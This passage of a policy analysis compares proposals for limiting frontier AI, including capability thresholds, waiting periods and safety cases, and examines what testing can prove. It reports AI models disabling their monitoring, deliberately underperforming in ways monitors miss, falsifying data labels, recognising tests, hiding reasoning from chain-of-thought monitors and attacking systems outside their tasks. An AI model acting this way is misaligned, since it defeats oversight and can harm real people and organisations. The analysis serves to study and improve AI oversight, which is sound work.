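Altman and Brockman worry that people could lose control of an AI system whose abilities go far beyond what they can understand, even if it tries to do what they want. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes their two principles. First, developers would agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and could raise that limit as safety techniques became more trusted and people became more capable. Second, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold along the way.

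Neither principle includes a date. If adequate safeguards took five years to develop, developers would have to stay below the threshold for that long, whereas under Amodei's fourth principle a company can simply wait until the period ends.

The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI chose it because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Starting there is sensible because much of the other evidence depends on monitorability. But a developer would have to gather its evidence on models below the threshold, then argue that its monitoring would also work on a stronger model that did not yet exist.

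A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without losing ground to rivals. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play. Amodei proposes a law that officials would enforce, but under his fourth principle a model becomes available for research unless they intervene. OpenAI's proposal would keep developers below the threshold until they had the evidence, but it doesn't name anyone who could make them comply.

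### Perplexity and Pachocki's doubts about it

A common limit requires a common measure of capability. In the 22 November essay "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea alongside other evaluations.

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2. If it always gave one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities given to the correct tokens, and raising the base of the logarithm to that power gives the perplexity.

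The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures. The last column converts them into the typical probability of a correct prediction, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
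| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a limit that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current methods for reading a model's chain of thought. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he considers this urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and progress might then outrun monitoring.

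He also lists serious weaknesses in the measure. Training data and test text differ between developers, so their scores are hard to compare. If a rival reports 0.72 on its own computer code, its model may be more capable than OpenAI's, which scored 0.76, or its code may just be more repetitive and easier to predict. The next group of transformative abilities is only 0.06 to 0.08 away from 0.76, so a small difference between test sets could decide whether a company had crossed the limit.

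A neutral body could keep a secret set of text and test every model on it. This would remove one source of error, but a model trained on similar text would still score better without necessarily being more capable at other tasks. OpenAI's published scores can't serve as a common test either, because they come from its private code and outsiders can't check them.

Pachocki's other doubts would remain even with a perfect test set. Perplexity doesn't translate directly into what a model can do, and nobody knows the lowest value it could reach. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep strengthening the model in other ways, such as training it to reason for longer. The test would also need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions to detect these gains. Altman called the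 essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, but The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the idea.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company finishes training Model B on 1 March 2027. It wants to sell the model, use it for ordinary office work, and have it help build a successor. On 10 April its testers discover that in a few trials the model switched off the software monitoring it. On 30 May, 90 days after training ended, they still don't know why.

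| | Certificate needed only for sale | Fixed 90-day wait before AI research | Amodei's combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | No restriction | No restriction | The company assesses the risks, and officials may block the run |
| **Office work from 1 March** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after another assessment, unless officials block it |
| **Work on the successor from 1 March** | Allowed | Forbidden until 30 May | Forbidden until at least 30 May |
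| **Sale from 1 March** | Forbidden until the regulator approves | Allowed | Allowed after outside testing, unless officials block it |
| **Fault found on 10 April** | The regulator withholds approval, but internal work continues | Nothing changes | Officials may block sale or internal use, or extend the wait |
| **Fault unexplained on 30 May** | Model B is still not on sale, but has helped with its successor for 90 days | Model B may start work on its successor | Model B may start work on its successor unless officials have acted |

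The certificate protects customers, but by the end of May the successor may already include code and training data from a model that disables its monitors. Under the fixed wait, Model B does no work on the successor before then, but customers may have been using Model B for three months. In both cases, the fault discovered in April does not change when Model B can start work on its successor.

Under the combined scheme, officials could respond to the fault by stopping sales, internal use or both. But if they did nothing, Model B could start work on its successor at the same time as under the fixed wait.

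OpenAI's limit would cover the successor itself. Suppose the limit is 0.70 on an agreed perplexity test and Model B scores 0.72. Perplexity falls gradually during pretraining, so the company could keep measuring it and stop before crossing the limit. To go further, it would have to demonstrate reliable monitoring, which would be difficult while it couldn't explain why Model B had switched its monitors off. It could still use Model B to build the successor up to the limit. The two proposals would therefore work better together than separately.

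### If the wait ends without good evidence

Under the fourth principle, the agency must act to keep Model B out of research after 30 May. If it does not act because it is short of staff or undecided, the company may proceed. The American drug law of 1938 also treated the agency's failure to act as approval.

Legislators could reverse the default by letting research use begin only after the wait had ended and a reviewer had accepted the company's evidence. A hurried approval would not let the company start sooner, and the model would stay out of research if questions remained unanswered when the wait ended. The drawback, which Westover also sees in safety cases, is that a strict reviewer might never be satisfied. Some people would welcome that result, but Congress should recognize the possibility before adopting the rule.

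Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait. The company could always choose to wait longer, and the embedded evaluators could recommend an extension. A one-year extension would have much the same effect as blocking the model from research, so the agency should have to follow the same kind of procedure as for a block, with published reasons and a date for reconsidering. Lifland doubts that officials could avoid disputed judgements about blocking models, because the methods for assessing risk are so poor. He would still rather leave those judgements to the government than to companies with money at stake.

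The 90-day minimum wait could easily become the normal one. A company would plan to start its research on day 91, with staff and computers ready, so each further week would cost it money. The agency would face the company's complaints immediately, while the benefit of a longer wait would be hard to see. Like the FDA under its review deadlines, the agency might treat day 90 as its deadline to approve the research.

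Amodei's proposal does include some pressure to wait longer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, so a state might require a longer wait. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new law. A company that started on day 91 despite an unexplained fault could not defend itself merely by showing that the waiting period had ended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day trial over time, though that would be voluntary.

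Lifland supports the wait but thinks the whole scheme is too weak. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

### Risk from use inside the company

The wait covers only one kind of internal use, so from 1 March Model B could still write the company's ordinary software and handle its email. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work is useful, and it covers only models the company has confirmed are safe to use internally. However, a deceptive model could mislead its developers while helping with that work.

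Testing is a more immediate danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, and a company would presumably run many evaluations during the waiting period. The scheme would have to rely on the other principles to make those tests safe. A risk assessment before internal deployment might be enough, but only if Congress wrote the law to count testing as deployment.

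The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would start the 60-day clock only when a company released its model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doesn't trust its model enough to release it shouldn't use it to build the next one. Starting the clock at release would prevent a company from quietly using an unreleased model to build a much stronger one.

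The two risks aren't always comparable, however. A model that could help strangers make a biological weapon might be too dangerous to sell, yet reasonably safe for 50 screened employees to use. Patel's rule would also reward early release, since every week spent on safeguards beforehand would delay the start of the waiting period. The rule would work only alongside a separate test that the model had to pass before sale.

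### Weak enforcement and protection for incumbents

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports risk assessments but asks who would audit them, decide what they must contain, and judge whether they were good enough. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily satisfy the letter of a rule requiring assessments if they wanted to, and that Anthropic could too. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

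He makes a similar complaint about testing. The leading companies already test their models and hire outsiders to test them, so a law requiring tests would change little unless bad results had consequences. Amodei's proposal to let officials block models is a partial answer, but they might never use that power. A law could instead name some results in advance, such as an unexplained attempt to disable monitoring, that would automatically keep a model out of use. Mowshowitz also doubts that evaluators are getting all the access Amodei promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

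More broadly, he objects that Amodei says careful companies can make the risks very small but doesn't explain why he believes this. He would like Anthropic to make a much better safety case, and Amodei to say clearly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, criticizes the scheme from the opposite direction. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

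The charge is weaker for most of the industry, because a start-up like Argil would not be covered unless it built frontier models. It is more serious for a company that has nearly caught up with the leaders. A $50 million compliance bill would hardly affect Anthropic, but it could matter a great deal to a challenger that was still losing money. The choice of measure could also favour incumbents. If regulators based a limit on OpenAI's perplexity test, for example, OpenAI would have the advantage of understanding that test best.

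The waiting period might instead narrow the leader's advantage. Anthropic's trial applies to a model that "advances the frontier", and under a law with that wording, only the leader's newest model would have to wait. A rival could use a model that merely matched the existing frontier for research at once. But if the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would wait and the leader would keep more of its advantage. Congress would have to choose between these versions, and companies would lobby for whichever suited them.

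In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that AI rules should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and not create a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. A waiting period limited to AI research does well on the first two criteria, because customers can use the model in the meantime. An agency that could extend the wait for one company but not for its rival would do badly on the third, unless the law specified what evidence justified an extension and applied the same test to everyone.

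## Whether developers can produce strong enough evidence

Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's movable limits would both hold a model back until its developer shows that the safeguards are adequate. Whether the developer can ever show this, and how long it takes, depends on what testing can prove. Engineers worked out one limit on what testing can prove in the early 1990s, when airliners had begun to rely on software to fly.

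### How much a clean record proves

If n independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three from drug trials puts the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. A manufacturer would therefore need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show by testing alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the workaround of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates together. That works only if the programs fail independently, and proving their independence would take just as much testing.

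Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that someone who starts with no firm opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it can collect failure-free tests much faster than an aircraft maker can. But customers also use the model far more often than people fly aircraft. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. The company would need three million tests without a failure to lower that limit to one failure a day, and over a billion to lower it to one a year. How low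 the limit needs to be depends on the harm a failure would do, since 300 badly formatted invoices would hardly matter but even one successful attack on a power grid would.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that was large by current standards. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had Astra produce the next step of each, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. No result reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. Astra also received 34 flags at the next level down, which covers actions such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so these figures are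 not estimates of the rates in public use.

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. Agents that communicate can influence one another, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, so 1,200 clean tests of agents working alone would reveal little about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. The tests must also resemble real use. A company can make them more representative by testing a wider range of tasks, but that may not help if the model can tell a test from real use.

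### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test ended. The cars would have passed even if the same test had been repeated a million times. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In either case, the 3/n limit on the failure rate would apply only to the system's behaviour in tests.

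Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, examined whether Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct can distinguish tests from real use. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the model's internal activity as it read prompts. The probe could separate test prompts from real ones, and it correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. The model therefore had the information it would need to behave differently during tests, but this doesn't prove that the model used that information.

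Apollo Research has encountered this problem repeatedly. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a longer-term goal. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it found no serious misalignment, but the model showed a great deal of awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

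Apollo then had three days to test Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

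Rodriguez summarises this by saying that testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo's conclusion was narrower. It concerned alignment and did not cover, for example, Astra's defences against misuse. It is still a serious admission, because alignment is the question that worries people most. OpenAI released the model based on other evidence, mainly its own.

The UK's AISI tested Astra in a situation more like the Hugging Face attack, using a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra had to solve difficult hacking exercises that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access apparently left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything its tools returned, so it couldn't reach any real system. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely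 on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Retries or bypasses after a safety monitor blocks an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
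| Falsifies data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Carries out a supply-chain attack outside its task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first and last rows both report tests of whether a model would attack something outside its assignment. Astra attacked none of the targets OpenAI planted in the first test, but it did attack outside its assignment in the last, which used a different simulation. Anyone who saw only the first four rows would miss this and conclude that Astra was much better behaved than its predecessor.

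AISI also varied the instructions. OpenAI's system card, which came out more than three weeks before AISI's post, gives separate counts. It reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but customers often give vague ones.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated, AISI's results overstate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

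### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Testers could worry less about evaluation awareness if a model's written reasoning reliably showed why it behaved well. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading that reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it writes.

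OpenAI measured that control by giving models harmless instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. AISI separately found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning. It put Astra's limit at problems of about 31 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's at under four minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

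The most troubling results concern deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

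These results mostly measure what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has not shown that Astra would try to do so in ordinary use. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better. In one sabotage test, Astra almost never got past a specialised monitor that saw everything. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide a long chain of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The biggest gap is therefore in detecting harm that leaves no suspicious action behind, such as deliberately scoring poorly on a test.

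Aircraft certifiers make up for the limits of testing by examining how a company developed its software, and Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to support their safety cases with the same kind of evidence. That requires a developer to know which of its choices produced which behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, yet Astra's control over that reasoning grew as training went on, and the company is still investigating why. Until it knows, a description of the training process can't do much to reassure a reviewer.

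OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It has not published the limit.

### That a model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer may need to show that its model can't do something, that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model has no harmful aims of its own. Current methods support these claims to very different degrees.

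Inability is the easiest claim to support when the task is far beyond the model. If biologists spend weeks trying to get useful help from a model and it keeps making elementary mistakes, they have good reason to think an amateur would get no further. The claim becomes less reliable as the model gets close to being able to do the task, because small changes in the test can then reverse the result.

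Whether Astra crossed the warning threshold in OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge depended on how its refusals were scored. The threshold was 80%, and Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as correct answers. OpenAI sensibly used the higher figure, but a developer that wanted to claim that its model lacked this knowledge could have chosen the lower one.

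Test results also depend on the time and tools that testers provide. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the hardest challenges, and OpenAI's system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own specialists gave Astra up to 64 assisting agents and had it attack a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. It also broke the defences of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. The two sets of tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other. But a company that had seen only Irregular's results might have argued plausibly that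 Astra couldn't carry out such attacks.

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Astra can now underperform on request without a monitor detecting it, so a low score needs stronger supporting evidence than it did a year ago. Testers can look for sudden drops in the model's scores, or train it on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Neither check is conclusive, but both are much easier than trying to establish a model's goals.

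### That safeguards resist misuse

The 3/n rule is a poor way to judge safeguards because attackers don't choose their requests at random. They keep changing a request until it works, then reuse it. A safeguard that stops 9,999 of 10,000 attempts offers little protection if the one that gets through works every time and somebody publishes it.

However, testers can measure how much effort an attack takes. OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. One part of the search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies, which had more information about the safeguards than a customer would, then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

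Another company, Gray Swan, tested whether hidden instructions in documents and web pages could make the model take harmful actions. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress, but an 8.5% success rate would still be high enough for most criminals.

Claims about safeguards are practical to test because a tester knows when an attack has worked, and the company can fix the weakness and test again. Outsiders can also check the result without trusting the company or the model. But OpenAI accepts that some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. A developer therefore can't claim that nobody will break its safeguards, though it can reasonably claim that doing so would take skilled people a long time, and support this with a record of failed attempts by such people. This argument no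 longer holds if someone steals the model's weights.

### That a model has no harmful aims

The third claim has the weakest support. Testers can check whether a model can build a working attack by examining the attack, but they have nothing comparable to examine when checking whether it would betray its users given a good opportunity. Good behaviour in a test could come from good aims or from awareness of the test, and more of the same tests won't distinguish the two.

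Astra attacked none of the planted targets in OpenAI's test, but the company acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face attack and didn't train Astra on it, so the result is some evidence that better behaviour had spread to unfamiliar situations. AISI also found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Astra probably behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in many ordinary situations, but the available evidence can't support anything close to the confidence regulators expect in an aircraft's safety. It also can't show how Astra would behave in situations that matter most and that no tester can safely create.

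### Reasons to expect better evidence

One answer to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, as OpenAI tried to do by replaying employees' tasks. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of those cases, far below Apollo's 50.6%. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This seems the most promising answer, although it counts only the awareness that a model writes down, and a model that is good at controlling its reasoning might not do so.

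Staged release avoids the problem more directly, because the evidence comes from real use instead of a test that may resemble it poorly. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited group and monitors it for misbehaviour while it uses tools. Suppose 1,000 customers use a model for a month without a serious failure. Littlewood and Strigini's result would then give about even odds of getting through the same amount of use again without one. A million customers would reach that amount in about 45 minutes, so a company has to expand slowly for the early stages to provide much evidence about the later ones. Staging works well for finding frequent, repairable faults, but it doesn't help with a disaster that must not happen even once.

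Researchers may also be able to examine a model's internals and rely less on what it writes. Nguyen and colleagues' probes could in principle reveal that a model has recognised a test even if the model doesn't say so. OpenAI already runs classifiers on Astra's internal activity to catch harmful answers, and is studying similar methods for misalignment. But to train a classifier to detect deception, researchers need reliable examples of a model deceiving people, and the deception that matters most may not resemble the examples they have.

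Alignment audits combine such methods. Investigators use a model's training data, behaviour and internals to search for whatever may be wrong with it, rather than running a fixed list of tests. OpenAI has begun to measure whether AI can help with audits, using six tasks in which a model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training from past experiments without being told what to look for. Six tasks are too few to support much confidence, but a great advantage of audits is that people can check how good they are.

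Incidents provide evidence beyond the tests that companies design. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote a test based on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in more than half of the runs. The test might have given warning if it had existed earlier. In July, AISI had an incident of its own during a routine hacking evaluation. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The programmer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. He is right that the incident is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. But it does prove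 that these models will act against real targets, which no simulation could prove.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the optimists' best example of tests stopping a release, and it is good evidence against the claim that companies will always find a way to pass their own tests. But a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose one candidate model in ten has dangerous aims, and the tests catch half of the dangerous models without ever rejecting a good one. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the tests catch 99%, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Stopping one model shows that the tests catch some problems, but not whether they catch half or nearly all of them.

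### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is the share of dangerous models that testers would miss. An independent body could estimate it by training some models to have a hidden harmful aim, mixing them with normal ones, and asking auditors to sort them. If the auditors found all of 30 planted aims, the upper limit on their miss rate would still be about 10%, by the rule of three. With 300, the limit would fall to 1%. The normal models are necessary because an auditor who flagged every model would otherwise get a perfect score. Critics could fairly object that planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, so success would be weaker evidence than failure. If auditors often missed planted aims, Westover's view that nobody can yet assess these models would be very hard to dispute.

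Researchers could also test whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour by suppressing the internal signal that probes detect and rerunning the same tests, or by making a simulation more convincing and checking whether the results change. AISI is already running follow-up experiments on how much Astra's suspicion of a simulation affects its attacks. Thousands of existing results would regain much of their value if models behave the same whether or not they believe they are being tested, but would be very weak evidence of good aims if models behave worse when they think a situation is real.

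Developers could publish predictions before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI has found that Astra's written reasoning mentions grading and monitoring about as often in real use as in its replayed tasks, which is encouraging. Developers could set a harder test by predicting how often a model will seriously misbehave in customers' use and having outsiders count the cases. Several accurate predictions in a row would justify more trust in the method, at least for faults common enough to count. Testing the next few models will also show whether the decline in monitorability was specific to Astra.

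None of these results would show how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Two people could therefore agree on every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released it. If a company announced in advance that it would withhold a model unless auditors could find at least 99% of planted aims, both sides would know what result the release depended on.

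## Whether delay can stand in for evidence

Testers don't know how many dangerous models they miss, and it could take years to find out. A government could respond by making companies wait, whatever the tests show. Critics think this would only postpone the harm, while supporters think a few months of repairs could do more for safety than another passed test.

### Why a date proves nothing

A trained model does not change during a pause. If a model switches off its monitoring software in March, an untouched copy will do the same in June under the same conditions. People will understand the fault better by then only if someone has studied it in the meantime.

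Setting a date also means guessing how long that study will take. Suppose a law requires a three-month wait and engineers need five months to find the cause of a fault. The company may then start using the model with the fault still in it. If the engineers need only one month, the company waits two months longer than necessary. A rule that the company must wait until it has repaired the fault avoids both mistakes, but only if someone can tell whether the repair has worked.

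A deadline can also make the evidence worse. FDA reviewers seem to have rushed some decisions when Congress set deadlines, and an AI company could spend a waiting period training its model to pass a particular test. The score would improve but become a less useful measure of how the model behaves elsewhere.

A waiting period should therefore be judged as Amodei judges a slowdown, by what researchers would do with the extra time. One reply to the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argued that a pause would be useful only insofar as people used it to set up ways of governing AI.

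Waiting produces evidence without a research programme in one situation, when a company may sell a model but not use it for AI research. Customers will then run into the model's faults during the wait. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of finding it, but customers who use the model a million times a day would encounter it about 90 times in 90 days. Someone still has to notice and report the fault, and the customers bear any harm. A model left unused during the wait provides no such evidence.

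### How work during a delay can reduce risk

Passing a test does not change the model either. It gives people a reason to think the model is already safe. If the test is poor, that reason is weak, and the staff who would run another round of tests might do more good by making repairs, which can make a dangerous model safe.

Carlsmith distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop AI safely) from risk evaluation (the ability to track how dangerous it is). A delay can help with either. OpenAI's September pause mostly brought safety progress, in the form of more secure test environments.

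How long a delay should last depends on what work is done during it. Carlsmith would mainly use the time for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of making later systems safe. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so a delay that relied on them alone might have to be very long. But the rules would have to leave enough computing power and capable enough models for the research. A six-month lag with no exception for safety work would deny researchers their best tools.

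Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use a pause to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers can solve the problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods for this to take more than a decade. A 90-day wait might be long enough to rebuild a network, but it would be too short for such a project.

People outside the company can use a delay too. Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, and releasing it today would let criminals break into 1,000 hospitals. If software makers spend three months fixing the flaws at 600 of them, a later release would expose only 400, even though the model is just as capable and nobody has tested it again. For this to work, the company would have to tell the software makers roughly what the model can find. Legislators could use the same months to hire inspectors or write rules for reporting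 incidents.

The world can also become more dangerous while everyone waits. Carlsmith gives the example of AI tools that help more people make biological weapons before defences improve. Delaying the most advanced systems would then do more harm, because safe versions of them might have helped with defence.

Westover adds another reason to slow down before good tests exist. He worries that if bad results can block a model, companies will avoid tasks where it might misbehave, such as hacking exercises. A fixed delay gives them no reason to avoid finding faults, because its length doesn't depend on what they find. A certification law could address this by specifying which tests companies must run, but lawmakers would have to know in advance which tests matter.

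### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose companies finish 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A strong test catches 80% of the dangerous models and a weak test catches 30%. Each test also wrongly fails 10% of the safe models, and models that fail stay out of use. A working delay is long enough for developers to repair half of the dangerous models, while in an idle delay they do nothing. All these figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate the real risk.

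| | Dangerous models in use | Safe models in use | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither test nor delay** | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| **Idle delay** | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| **Weak test** | 70 | 810 | 8% |
| **Working delay** | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| **Working delay, then weak test** | 35 | 855 | 4% |
| **Strong test** | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| **Working delay, then strong test** | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

The weak test improves only slightly on releasing everything, and it rejects 90 safe models. The working delay does better without rejecting any. It would beat any test that had the weak test's rate of false alarms and caught fewer than about 57% of the dangerous models. The strong test beats the delay. A second delay that repaired half of the remaining dangerous models would cut the dangerous share to 2.5%, about level with the strong test, but a third would remove only another 1.25 percentage points.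 Carlsmith likewise expects the early part of a slowdown to achieve the most, because researchers can start with the easier problems.

The 4% figure holds only if the weak test catches the same share of the faults left after repairs as it did of the original ones. This may be too optimistic, because developers mostly repair the faults they can see. Suppose the 50 models they repair include all 30 that the weak test would have caught. The test then catches none of the remaining 50 but still rejects 95 safe models, so 5.5% of the models in use are dangerous, which is slightly worse than with the delay alone. Combining the two gives the full benefit only if the repairs also fix some faults that the test would miss.

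A delay can even do harm. If developers used the delay to train their models to pass the strong test without making them any safer, the test might catch only 30% of dangerous models instead of 80%. The share of dangerous models in use would rise from 2.4% to 8%, and officials who still trusted the test would think it was 2.4%.

The table also leaves out the losses from withholding models and from releasing dangerous ones. A three-month delay holds back all 1,000 models, whereas the test holds back only those that fail, though perhaps permanently. If a dangerous model could kill millions of people, even a 1.2% share would be far too high.

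### When a schedule can replace a test

Delay can replace testing only if developers can use the time to make dangerous models safer without knowing which ones they are. This is sometimes possible. For example, a company can close a gap in its network without finding out which model would have escaped through it, or change a training method that encourages all of its models to cheat. But if developers must find the faulty model before they can fix it, delay is useful only if they also have a good test.

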